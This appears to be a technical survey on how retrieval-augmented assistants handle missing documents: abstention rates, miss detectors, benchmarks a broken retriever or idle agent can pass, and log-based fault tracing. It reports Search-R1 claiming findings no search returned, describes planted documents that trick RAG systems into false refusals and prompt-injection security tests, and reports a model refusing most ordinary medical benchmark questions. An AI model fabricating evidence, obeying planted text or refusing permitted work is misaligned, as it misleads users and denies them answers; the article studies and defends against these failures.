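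With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Accuracy on answerable questions did not change, but the design guaranteed this, because the tool never reported a miss for them. A real search tool would have to predict its misses and would sometimes be wrong.

### The same hole in different models

The averages above leave out three models that mostly ignored the reports. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the abstention rate on Natural Questions and the second is the rate on HotpotQA, always with the answer removed:

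| Model | Ordinary search | Miss reported with an explanation | Ordinary search, with an instruction in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% / 12.3% | 90.7% / 97.3% | 19.5% / 17.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% / 41.3% | 99.6% / 100% | 33.5% / 51.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% / 40.7% | 34.2% / 80.3% | 24.9% / 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% / 2.3% | 1.6% / 4.0% | 11.3% / 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% / 2.0% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 21.4% / 20.0% |
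| Search-R1 | 0% / 0% | 0.8% / 0.7% | not tested |

For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 together, the tool's explanation raised abstention only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence brought it to 17.3%. For the first three models, the explanation worked better than the instruction, with abstention at 83.7% compared with 32.3%. Haiku abstained most with the most explicit message, which added advice to answer "unknown" and doubled its abstention rate on Natural Questions to 69.6%.

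Search-R1 is a small model whose developers trained it to search and rewarded it only for correct answers. When told that a search had found nothing, it searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. In another run, which ended in the right answer, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after four searches that were all reported as finding nothing.

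Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly relied on memory. After a reported miss, 39% of their answers were correct and 43% were wrong, and about 14% of the runs ended without an answer. The researchers scored answers by matching text, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently. Opus 5.5 did not search at all in 12% of the Natural Questions runs and 18% of the HotpotQA runs, so messages from the search tool could not have influenced it in those runs.

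The same index hole can therefore make one model refuse and another answer fluently. An operator who tracks the refusal rate of an assistant built on Qwen3-8B would soon notice if searches began to return empty lists, because the model then abstains on roughly nine in ten questions of this kind. If the operator switched to Sonnet 5.5, the same fault would barely change the refusal rate, because that model abstained on 2.3% and 3.3% of questions when it received an empty list.

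Tracking overall accuracy may not reveal missing documents. With ordinary search, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered 54% of the questions correctly from the intact index and 37% with the answer removed. If the documents needed for a tenth of all questions were missing, overall accuracy would drop by 0.1 × (54 − 37) = 1.7 percentage points, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation.

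The experiment doesn't show how the stronger models would respond to a question about unpublished facts, such as a company's refund policy. But their many wrong answers suggest that they don't reliably abstain when they can't answer correctly from memory.

### Predicting a miss from the results

In the experiment, the researchers told the tool which answers were missing. A real tool would need a detector that judges the returned passages. Chandradevan and colleagues tried three types:

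- A *score-based predictor* uses statistics of the search scores, such as the gap between the best passage and the fifth. It adds almost no delay.
- A *reranker* reads the query together with each passage and scores their relevance. The tool reports a miss if even the best passage scores below a threshold.
- A *language-model judge* decides for each passage whether it could support an answer. The tool drops the rejected passages and reports a miss if none is left.

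The researchers set the thresholds of the first two on separate questions, so that the tool would wrongly report a miss for at most 5% of the answerable ones. They also tried the reranker with a limit of 10%. The judge had no such limit. Recall here is the share of questions with a hole for which the tool reported at least one miss. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, again with Natural Questions first:

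| Detector | Recall | False reports on answerable questions | Abstention on questions with a hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.2% / 12.3% |
| Score-based predictor | 16.0% / 37.0% | 5.4% / 7.0% | 25.7% / 25.7% |
| Reranker, 5% limit | 25.7% / 39.3% | 4.3% / 6.0% | 29.2% / 32.0% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 46.3% / 61.0% | 8.2% / 11.3% | 45.1% / 45.0% |
| Language-model judge | 61.1% / 71.0% | 28.4% / 34.3% | 53.7% / 57.0% |
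| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 90.7% / 97.3% |

Abstention rose almost in step with recall. For a model that responds to reports of a miss, the detector is therefore the weak point.

False reports matter more than the table suggests, because most questions to a useful system are answerable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer in the index. At the Natural Questions rates, the reranker with the 5% limit would report about 26 of the 100 real misses and about 39 false ones among the other 900 questions, so only 40% of its reports would be right. The judge would report 61 real misses and 256 false ones, so only 19% of its reports would be right.

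A false report does not always lower accuracy, since the model may search again or may already have been about to answer wrongly. The judge lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only about one percentage point with Qwen3-8B, but from 32% to 24% with Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA.

A threshold set for one model may also fail for another. The researchers calibrated the detectors on searches by Qwen3-8B. When Haiku ran the searches, the score-based predictor wrongly reported a miss for 13.6% and 12.3% of answerable questions, more than twice the intended limit. Haiku tends to search several times per question, so there are more chances for a false alarm.

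Even a perfect detector of missing evidence would not show the operator why the evidence is missing. If the missing evidence were a refund rule, for example, the detector's report would be the same whether nobody had written the rule, someone had deleted it by accident, or the search had ranked it too low to be retrieved.

### Removing a document from every retrieval path

The Wikipedia experiment used a single search index, but many assistants can reach a document in several ways. A test that blocks only some of those ways leaves the document available.

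In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe a research assistant that runs on a university group's own computers and searches about 68,500 scientific papers. They chose 50 questions that each depend on one paper. They built a *shadow corpus*, a copy of the collection without the 49 papers those questions depend on and their 2,247 chunks, and asked every question against both versions. Before each run, they confirmed that the main index contained all 49 papers and the shadow contained none.

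In an earlier version of the test, the assistant could still reach papers that were meant to be withheld, because the developers had added a separate index of text chunks after designing the shadow corpus. The test was invalid until they noticed this and made a shadow of the second index too. They also switched off web access, because the assistant could otherwise have found the same papers through scholarly services.

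He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, found a similar leak in a system for UK building regulations. The system uses LightRAG, which searches both text chunks and a graph of entities and relationships extracted from the documents. A filter withheld the text chunks of a legitimate amendment, but in 14 of 16 measurable cases the amendment's wording still reached the model through descriptions in the graph. An experimenter who checked only the text chunks would have believed the amendment was gone and might have attributed the correct answers to the model's memory.

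With both indexes covered, the assistant of Fischer and colleagues usually declined once the paper was gone:

| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention with the paper present | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Abstention with the paper removed | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Questions answered correctly with the paper present | 32 | 27 | 20 |
| Of these, after removal: abstained | 28 | 24 | 16 |
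| Still correct | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Unclassified | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The pairing is necessary because the assistant declined 30% to 42% of the questions even with the right paper in the index (first row), so a single refusal is weak evidence that a paper is missing. A refusal is much stronger evidence if the assistant answered the same question correctly before the removal. Each model answered only 20 to 32 questions correctly before the removal, so the exact rates are uncertain.

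These models abstained far more often than Claude Opus 5.5 did on Wikipedia questions, probably not only because they lacked knowledge of the subject. On a larger set of 199 questions from the same benchmark, the three models got 34% to 41% right without any documents, but the assistant got only 4% of its 50 questions right with the source papers removed. Its reading tool must quote the sentence that supports an answer or report that it found none, which probably discourages answers from memory.

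Web access can hide missing papers, just as a model's memory can. When Qwen3.8 could search only the local papers, it abstained on 55 of the 199 questions. With web access restored, it answered 41 of those 55 correctly. This is good for users, but if the local index lost papers, the web results would conceal much of the damage.

The opposite error occurred when the researchers replaced the assistant's repeated searches with a single top-5 search. Every source paper was in the collection, yet Qwen3.6 abstained on 75% of the questions, compared with 23% when it had no documents. Fischer and colleagues think the model concluded that it could not answer when the retrieved abstracts lacked the requested detail. Accuracy was also lower with the single search than with no documents, at 13% compared with 34%.

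The assistant has two features that help separate such cases. When its reading tool finds no answer, it returns one of five outcomes:

- It read the document, and the answer is not there.
- It could not extract the text, for example from a scanned page.
- The reference matched several documents.
- The document is outside the part of the collection that the user selected.
- The document is neither in the collection nor available to download.

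Only the first is a real negative result, and only for that document. With the second feature, when a user restricts a search to part of the collection, the search tool also gives the number of results in the whole collection. If the restricted search finds no papers and the full search finds twelve, the restriction may be hiding the answer. The extra query adds little work, and a company assistant could use it to check its customer-type filter.

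### When search overturns a correct refusal

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that have no proper answer as asked, because they contain a false premise, leave out necessary context or ask for something nobody knows. These questions differ from those affected by an index hole, which do have an answer somewhere. Each question hides its flaw in a chain of two to five reasoning steps. Each model received every question twice, once without a search tool and once with up to eight searches of Wikipedia. A refusal counted as correct only if the model identified the flaw.

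Search overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of the refusals that had been correct without it, depending on the model. It turned only 4.2% to 16.9% of the other responses into correct refusals. The two ranges have different bases, since most responses were not correct refusals to begin with. Approximate counts for three of the models give a fairer comparison:

| Model | Correct refusals without search | Lost with search | Gained with search | Correct refusals with search |
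|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 368 | 75 | 88 | 381 |
| GPT-5.4 | 253 | 92 | 63 | 224 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 306 | 206 | 44 | 144 |

Nine of the ten models gave fewer correct refusals with search than without it. GPT-5.4 had a small net loss, and Qwen3.6-27B's total fell by more than half.

When a model stopped refusing a question once it had search, it did not always give a false answer instead. Qwen3.6-27B used all eight of its searches without answering on 55% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 almost always answered and accepted the flawed premise on 73%. Some of the changes are also due to chance, because each model was tested on each question only once with search and once without. A language model labeled the replies, and human reviewers agreed with 75 of the 86 labels they checked.

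A fall in refusals is therefore not in itself evidence of better retrieval. A working search can return passages about the people and places in a flawed question, and the model may then build an answer from those passages. When models with search did refuse, 85% to 98% of their refusals, depending on the model, identified the actual flaw.

### Documents planted to cause a refusal

A single planted document can also make a system refuse to answer a chosen question, as Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG*. The attacker needs to be able to add content but not to delete it. A business owner might do this to keep an assistant from summarising bad reviews.

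The system then replies that it lacks the information, or that an answer would be unsafe or misleading. These reasons are false, because the genuine documents are still in the index, and in the main tests four of the five retrieved passages were genuine. Every component runs normally, so a check for failed calls or empty results finds nothing.

The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of two collections. Depending on the set-up, a planted document blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered. Documents prepared for one of these models blocked only 0% to 13% when used against eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a small test, documents aimed directly at three larger models blocked one to three of ten questions. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor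 guide to current systems.

This kind of sabotage is hard to detect from overall statistics. In the experiment, no planted document appeared in the results for any question other than its target. One blocked question among thousands would not noticeably change the refusal rate, and a known-answer probe would reveal the problem only if it used that question.

Shafran and colleagues tested several defences:

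| Defence | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out text that a language model finds improbable | Separated planted from genuine documents well | An attacker could aim for more natural text |
| Rephrase the question | Planted documents blocked only 2% to 16% | 5% to 14% of ordinary questions lost their answer |
| Retrieve ten passages instead of three | Blocking fell from 72% to 26% for one model, but only from 60% to 51% for another | Longer prompts |
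| Train the model to ignore instructions in documents | Blocking fell to 20% or less with the better of two methods | The model may also ignore legitimate instructions |

Rephrasing the question is also a simple way to check a suspicious refusal. If the reworded question gets an answer that a retrieved passage supports, the first refusal was unsound. This doesn't prove sabotage, because an ordinary search can also miss a document under one wording and find it under another.

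A more specific check would compare the reply generated from all retrieved passages with the replies generated when each passage is left out in turn. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a defence that generates answers this way. If leaving out one passage turned a refusal into a supported answer, that passage would be the likely cause. With five passages, the check needs six answers instead of one, so it suits an investigation better than everyday use. The RAGuard defence targets planted false information, and its value for diagnosing refusals is untested.

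*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examines planted documents that cause a system to give evasive replies instead of outright refusals. A detection system that counts only outright refusals can miss these failures.

Defences can also cause unsound refusals. He planted false values in the building-regulation system and tested three layers of protection in every combination. One layer checked each answer against its cited evidence and withheld any answer it could not confirm. Every combination that included this layer refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy on an untampered index fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main tests, the layer never identified a contradiction between an answer and its evidence, and it blocked false values because it blocked most answers. He therefore recommends that researchers publish the refusal rate and the accuracy on untampered documents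 alongside any attack success rate.

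## Test sets that a broken retriever can pass

The verification layer described by He kept out planted values mainly because it withheld most answers. Similarly, if the correct response to every question in a test set is to decline, a failed search component that finds nothing may well raise the score.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team tests the company assistant on 100 knowledge-gap questions, such as ones about contract types the company has never offered. The healthy system refuses 80 of them and answers the other 20 falsely, often because a loosely related passage misleads the model. Then the index fails, and the connecting code passes empty lists to the model. Without misleading passages, the model refuses 90 of the questions, so the test score rises by ten percentage points during the outage.

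The team then adds 100 questions that the documents do answer. The healthy system gets 85 right, refuses 5 and gets 10 wrong. The broken system gets none right. If it again refuses 90 and answers 10 wrongly, the results are:

| Measure | Healthy system | Dead retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unanswerable questions | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 85 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
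| Total | 165 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Share of all refusals that concern unanswerable questions | 94% | 50% |
| Score with 1 point per correct answer, −4 per wrong answer and 0 per refusal | −35 | −80 |
| The same with −9 per wrong answer | −185 | −180 |

The healthy system now has a much higher total. But someone who sees only "90 out of 200" could mistake the broken system for a mediocre one. The first two rows, at 90% and 0%, point much more clearly to a failed retriever. So does the 50% in the fourth row, which a system that refused questions at random would also get.

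The scores also depend on the mix of questions. If a fraction u of the questions is unanswerable, the healthy system scores 0.80u + 0.85(1 − u) and the broken one scores 0.90u. The broken system scores higher when u exceeds about 0.89, which is quite possible in a suite written only to test refusals.

The scoring rule in the last two rows discourages guessing but doesn't reliably expose a broken retriever. With a penalty of 9, the broken system scores higher because it gives 20 wrong answers and the healthy one gives 30. A system that refused all 200 questions would score 0, which is more than either system scores under either penalty.

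Partial faults are harder to detect. If a tenth of the answerable questions lose their documents, the expected number of correct answers falls from 85 to 76.5, and the total from 165 to 156.5. If the team drew 100 new answerable questions for each release, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Asking the same questions before and after a release and comparing the replies one by one removes much of this random variation.

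### Eighteen questions that the documents did not answer

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied such a penalty to three commercial RAG products. They took 1,000 short factual questions from a public benchmark, collected one web page for each and uploaded the same pages to all three products. A check then showed that 18 of the pages did not state the answer. The researchers kept the questions for those pages as knowledge-gap questions instead of finding better pages. They asked each product every question three times, for a total of 54 attempts per product at the knowledge-gap questions.

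A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost 4 and a refusal earned 0. If a system has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so a system that is less sure than that should decline. On a knowledge-gap question, any answer cost 4 points, even a factually correct one, because the documents could not have supported it. The results were:

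| System | Correct | Refused | Correct when it answered | Knowledge-gap questions answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's product | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 | 0.862 |
| Google's product | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai's product | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not scored | −1.933 |

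Google's product had the highest accuracy and answered nearly all the knowledge-gap questions, which it should have declined. Of those 53 answers, 33 were factually correct, presumably from the model's memory, so they counted as successes under ordinary accuracy.

The last row gives a rough idea of how a system scores when retrieval fails completely and the model answers from memory. A model that refused every question would score 0, well below the three products but almost two points above GPT-5.4 without documents. It would have a perfect record on knowledge-gap questions, but the 982 answerable questions in this test set would reveal the failure.

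Eighteen questions is a small sample, and Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate CustomGPT.ai from OpenAI on this measure. It is also not entirely clear that the gaps are real. The paper describes a check against the whole collection, but it explains each gap only by the page collected for that question, and one of the other 999 pages could contain the answer.

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest rate on the knowledge-gap measure that the paper emphasises. They disclose this, published their logs, and used graders that did not know which product had written a reply. Their product also came last of the three on the average score. The researchers discovered only afterwards that OpenAI's and Google's products had been instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's had not. None of this is likely to explain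 the gap between Google's and OpenAI's products, which received the same instruction.

### Tracing each failure to its cause

The scoring rule gives 0 points to a refusal whether the documents lack the answer or the search missed it. Do Rosario and colleagues therefore tried to assign every penalised response to one of three causes:

- a retrieval failure, if the answer was not in the retrieved passages
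- a generation failure, if the passages contained the answer and the model did not use it
- a judging error, if the grader was wrong

In pilot runs, the researchers compared the retrieved passages with the correct answers. In a third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product, the passages contained the answer, so repairing the search would not have helped. One part of the paper describes all of these failures as abstentions, but another includes wrong answers among them, so abstentions may account for less than a third.

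In the main test, the researchers checked only whether a reply had citations. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained on 289 questions that the documents answered. It gave no citations in 258 of these cases, which the researchers interpret as the search returning nothing. If they are right, about nine in ten of these abstentions began with a retrieval miss. But a product might also omit citations whenever it declines to answer, in which case their absence would not be evidence of a failed search. Researchers would need to see the retrieved passages to determine which explanation is correct.

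The paper describes abstention after a retrieval gap as correct handling that reduces accuracy but not trust. That is fair to the model, which should not invent an answer, but too generous to the system as a whole, because the documents contained the answer and the user did not get it. A test report should therefore count abstentions on answerable questions separately. Here they made up about one in ten replies to those questions.

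The test software also failed silently. A small model sorted replies into answers and abstentions, and trial runs showed that it was failing without raising an error. Its fallback would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer. Later, the graders' APIs reached their daily limits, and 815 of 11,080 gradings were missing a vote. When the researchers added the missing votes, 12 grades changed, 10 of them in favour of CustomGPT.ai's product.

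They also excluded API errors and persistently empty responses from the scores, instead of counting them as abstentions, and disclosed each exclusion. This is sensible for comparing products, but an operator who copies the rule has to report the number of exclusions next to the score. Otherwise an outage that produces only errors would shrink the test set and leave the score almost unchanged.

### Models that refuse when they know the answer

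The generation failures show that a refusal on an answerable question does not prove that the search failed. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured how much the passages themselves affect refusals. They first asked small open models questions without documents, sampling 16 answers to each, to find out which answers a model usually knew. They then added ten irrelevant passages, or nine irrelevant passages and one that contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B responded to the questions it usually knew as follows:

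| Passages supplied | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant | 14.5% | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model failed to give most of the answers it could give without documents. Fischer and colleagues' assistant had a similar problem. It abstained far more often after a single search than with no documents.

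For this model, a refusal was a fairly good sign that no relevant passage had arrived, because one such passage was enough to stop the refusals. Training a model to refuse can weaken that link. Zhou and colleagues tried several training methods on the same model:

| Training | Refused with ten irrelevant passages | Refused with one relevant passage among ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0% |
| "I don't know" as the target for questions it could not answer | 67.8% | 6.6% |
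| The same target, with irrelevant passages in the training prompts | 27.0% | 17.1% |
| Correct answers only, with relevant passages in the prompts | 0% | 0% |

These figures again cover only questions that the model could usually answer on its own. The third method gave the best overall accuracy when every passage was irrelevant, but it also made the model refuse about one in six of these questions even when the answer was in the prompt. An operator could easily blame the search for those refusals. The fourth method removed all refusals, including the ones that would have been right. The model is small and dates from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

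The two studies would score the same reply in opposite ways. Suppose a model knows a public fact, receives ten irrelevant passages and declines to answer. Zhou and colleagues count this as an error, because the model could have answered. By contrast, Do Rosario and colleagues would count it as correct if the documents lacked the fact, and would take off 4 points for an answer from memory. The first rule suits a general assistant that uses search as an aid, and the second suits an assistant that should answer only from company documents. A tester has to choose one of these rules before interpreting the refusal rate.

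### Detecting a flaw and naming it

Some tests also check the reason a model gives for refusing. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with questions that models could answer from the supplied text. They had language models alter the question or the text to introduce one of six flaws:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A "bat" could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment |
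| Contradiction | The text gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The name of the chief executive is absent |
| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the text gives two salaries |
| Opinion instead of fact | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives their dimensions |

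Each flaw could be slight, clear or severe. A model was supposed to answer despite a slight flaw, but refuse if the flaw was clear or severe and give the code for that flaw. The researchers kept an altered question only if every model on a panel approved it. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document version and 88.3% from the multi-document version.

The best of over 30 models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, gave the right code for 73.0% of the flawed single-document questions. Its rate fell to 36.1% on questions with several documents, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

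Muhamed and colleagues conclude that detecting a flaw and naming it are separate skills. In the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. When it had to name a flaw, it chose the right category 54.1% of the time. GPT-4o would have scored very well on a test made up only of flawed questions, because refusing is always correct on such a test, just as it was on the 100 unanswerable questions that favoured the broken retriever.

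The models also used "missing information" as a catch-all. It made up a quarter of all responses in the single-document test, well above its share of the questions, and models often chose it when the real problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. This reason therefore gives an operator only weak evidence that the search failed, because a model may also give it when it has the right document but misjudges the problem.

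RefusalBench can't detect a broken retriever because it puts the text directly into the prompt. A team could run it while the production index is down and still get the usual score. None of its six codes means "the search failed", so an operator using the scheme would need to add that code and give the model a reliable signal for when to use it. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may name flaws better, but they would still have no code for a failed search.

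### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Agent benchmarks can reward inaction in the same way. τ-bench tests customer-service agents that can look up and change records, such as flight bookings. It compares the final state of the database with the expected state and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text. In one task, a user requests a refund for a non-refundable flight, and the agent should check the ticket and refuse. An agent that does nothing would also pass, because the correct final state is an unchanged database and the task requires no particular text.

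An agent that stops immediately also leaves the database unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. Tasks that require only trivial text, such as the number "4", have the same weakness, because an agent can include that text by chance or by returning all the data it has.

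In the version of τ-bench tested in 2025, an airline agent whose tools all failed could score up to 38% by politely declining every request. A score of 50% would then be only 12 percentage points better than doing nothing. Publishing the do-nothing score next to every result would let readers see the difference. A better remedy is to require evidence that the agent looked up the ticket before it refused.

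A broken agent can also do well on security tests, because it is less able to do harm. These tests often use *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. *Heads of Security* (2026) tests defences against such attacks on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. If a run exceeds a token limit, the researchers stop it and score both the user's task and the attacker's task as failed. The run then counts as a successful defence, even though the defence may have played no part in stopping the attack. Only the failed user task shows that something went wrong, so readers need the scores for both tasks.

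WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, also measures both. It has 84 combinations of tasks and attacks, and 37 harmless tasks to check whether the agent still works. But an agent could complete at least one of the original user tasks without reading the attack. That task was to comment "we are working on it" on an issue in a software project, and the attacker's text was in the issue's description. If the description failed to load, an agent could still post the comment without seeing the attack, and so pass both measures.

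*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a repair in which the agent must read the issue description and post one comment if it mentions critical data loss and a different comment otherwise. The user's task then depends on the same text as the attack. To catch an agent that can't read the text, the test still needs some issues that mention data loss and some that don't, because an agent that always posted the second comment would be right on every issue that didn't mention it.

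### Blocked responses counted as wrong answers

Scoring can also make a refusal look like a lack of ability. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and three other models on eight medical benchmarks, without retrieval. On RareBench, where models must name the most likely rare diseases from a list of symptoms, Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions. Each time, the API returned empty text and gave "refusal" as the reason for stopping.

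In the results table, Claude Fable 5's first diagnosis is correct in 0.36% of cases, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models. According to the paper, this figure comes from the six responses that the researchers could score, but no number of correct answers out of six gives 0.36%. Four out of 1,122 does, so the calculation evidently counted the refusals as wrong answers. Four correct answers out of the six scored responses would be 67%, but six responses are too few to show much.

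A second run repeated the 1,115 refused questions with a prompt that no longer described the model as a clinical decision support system. Claude Fable 5 answered 104 of them, and its first diagnosis was correct for 39.4% of those it answered. This figure isn't comparable with the other models' results on the full set, because the model chose which questions to answer. It does rule out near-zero ability as the explanation for the first score.

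The effect was smaller on other benchmarks. On MedQA and PubMedQA, it still decided whether Claude Fable 5 came last or first among the four models, while on MedXpertQA the model led either way:

| Benchmark | Refused | Accuracy with refusals counted as wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Other models, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
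| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text version (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5% to 54.6% |

Leaving out refusals can inflate a model's score if it refuses the hardest questions. This probably didn't happen on MedQA, because the other three models all correctly answered 83.3% of the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused or got wrong. On MedXpertQA the share was only 13.0%, so the refused questions may have been harder. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that all four models answered.

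Some of these refusals may involve a component that did not run. Anthropic's documentation describes a fallback in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles queries that trigger a safety filter, but the API listed Claude Fable 5 as the model in all 1,945 refused responses across the eight benchmarks. The researchers found no sign of the fallback and could not determine what caused the blocks.

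The practical problem for a tester is the empty text, which software might record as a wrong answer, an abstention or an outage if it ignores the reason for stopping. On a set of unanswerable questions, the software could even record 1,115 correct refusals. Okonkwo and colleagues logged the reason for every response, so readers can reconstruct the calculation behind the 0.36%.

### Scoring the reason for stopping

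*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that agents can't pass by doing nothing. In 175 of its 656 cases, the correct outcome is to take no action, but the agent must first complete the lookups that establish why, so one that stops immediately fails. Across ten combinations of model and agent software, 21.7% to 62.9% of runs on these cases stopped too early. τ-bench's check of the final state can't distinguish those runs from ones that completed the lookups before declining to act.

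The agent must also report the right reason for stopping. "BLOCK" means the evidence rules the action out, for example because a detail of the request is wrong. "DEFER" means necessary evidence is missing. In one case, a user wanted a backdated refund for a subscription but had no proof of cancellation. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, searched the cancellation records. The search was marked complete and returned no results. A second lookup returned the status of the refund conditions as "incomplete". The agent issued no refund and reported BLOCK, but the expected answer was DEFER, so it scored 0.

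That is a strict result for an agent that completed every required lookup and did no harm. The second lookup listed the conditions as incomplete rather than violated, which supports DEFER. BLOCK would be defensible if the records were certain to contain every cancellation. The user could send the missing proof after a DEFER but would have little reason to after a BLOCK.

This agent rarely made such mix-ups. It succeeded in 63.4% of the no-action runs and stopped too early in 34.9%, which leaves at most 1.7% for wrong labels and all other errors. For DeepSeek-V4 in its own software, the remainder was 15.5%, though that includes runs in which the agent took an action it should have avoided.

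Lin and colleagues also separate infrastructure failures from the agents' decisions, and never count an unfinished run as a refusal. In a finished run, though, DEFER would be the right label whether the search had completed without finding proof or had timed out. The benchmark would give full marks in both cases, provided the agent had made the required lookups.

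## Finding the broken stage from logs

A *trace* records each step the software took to answer one question. An operator needs one to tell whether a search found nothing or timed out. If the trace has little detail, the operator may have to guess what failed, as Do Rosario and colleagues found when they had only citations to work from.

### What a trace has to contain

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant for the enterprise refund period and gets the reply "I could not find that information." The rule is in the sales handbook. An invented trace of this question might look like this:

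| Field | Recorded value | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Query as sent | "enterprise refund period" | The rewritten query kept the meaning |
| Filters | `customer_type = "enterprise"` | The value matches the label in the index |
| Index version | Built on 2 October with embedding model A | The application embedded the query with model B |
| Status | 200, 5 of 5 shards searched | No timeout and no missing shard |
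| Result count | 40 | The filter left enough candidates |
| Scores | Best 0.11, threshold 0.50 | The threshold removed all 40 |
| Passages delivered to the model | 0 | The model had nothing to answer from |
| Model's own answer | "I could not find that information." | The model followed its instructions |
| Rule that replaced the answer | None | The user received the model's own words |

The easiest approach is to start from the refusal and work backwards. No rule replaced the model's answer, and the model received no passages, so the fault lies before the model. The search returned 40 candidates, but the relevance threshold discarded them because their scores were low. Probably either no chunk is about enterprise refunds or the scores are meaningless. The index version suggests the scores are meaningless, because embeddings from models A and B aren't comparable. To confirm this, the operator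 can embed the query with model A and search again. If the handbook chunk now comes first with a high score, the mismatch caused the refusal.

Without the index version, the low scores would look like a gap in the documents, and the operator would probably accept the refusal as sound. Without the result count, the operator would know only that the model received nothing, which also happens when code turns a timeout into an empty list. The software has to save these values while handling the question. If someone rebuilds the index the next day, repeating the search will work and won't show what originally failed.

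### From API calls to pipeline stages

Few operators have time to read every trace. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) present RAGLog in *From Logs to Faults*. The tool analyses a RAG system's logs and identifies the faulty stage, without needing reference answers or changes to the system's code.

The pipeline sends its outgoing calls through a proxy, a program that forwards each call and records its address, content, status code and time. A second proxy records the user's question and the final answer. RAGLog then assigns each call to one of five stages: the rewriter, which turns the question into a search query; the embedder; the retriever; the reranker; or the generator, which writes the answer. It mostly uses rules, such as looking for "embed" in a call's address, and uses a language model when no rule matches. The rules alone correctly assigned all 80,778 calls from the five pipelines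 in the study.

Vendors name their data fields differently, so RAGLog next copies each call's data into a common record. In a reranker call, for example, the vendor's `documents` field becomes "retrieved chunks" and its `results` field becomes "reranked chunks". RAGLog works out this mapping once for each pipeline. If the vector database runs inside the application and makes no network call, RAGLog takes the retrieved chunks from the reranker's input instead. The proxy doesn't support PostgreSQL's protocol, so it would not record a pgvector search.

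RAGLog then measures each stage with three types of check:

- Rules compare wording. They can detect that a rewritten query has lost a year or that the embedder received a misspelt name.
- A small embedding model compares meanings, for example between the question and the best chunk. This group of checks also flags an answer written from an empty context and a refusal despite a relevant chunk.
- Five prompts to a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5 by default, look for faults that require understanding the text.

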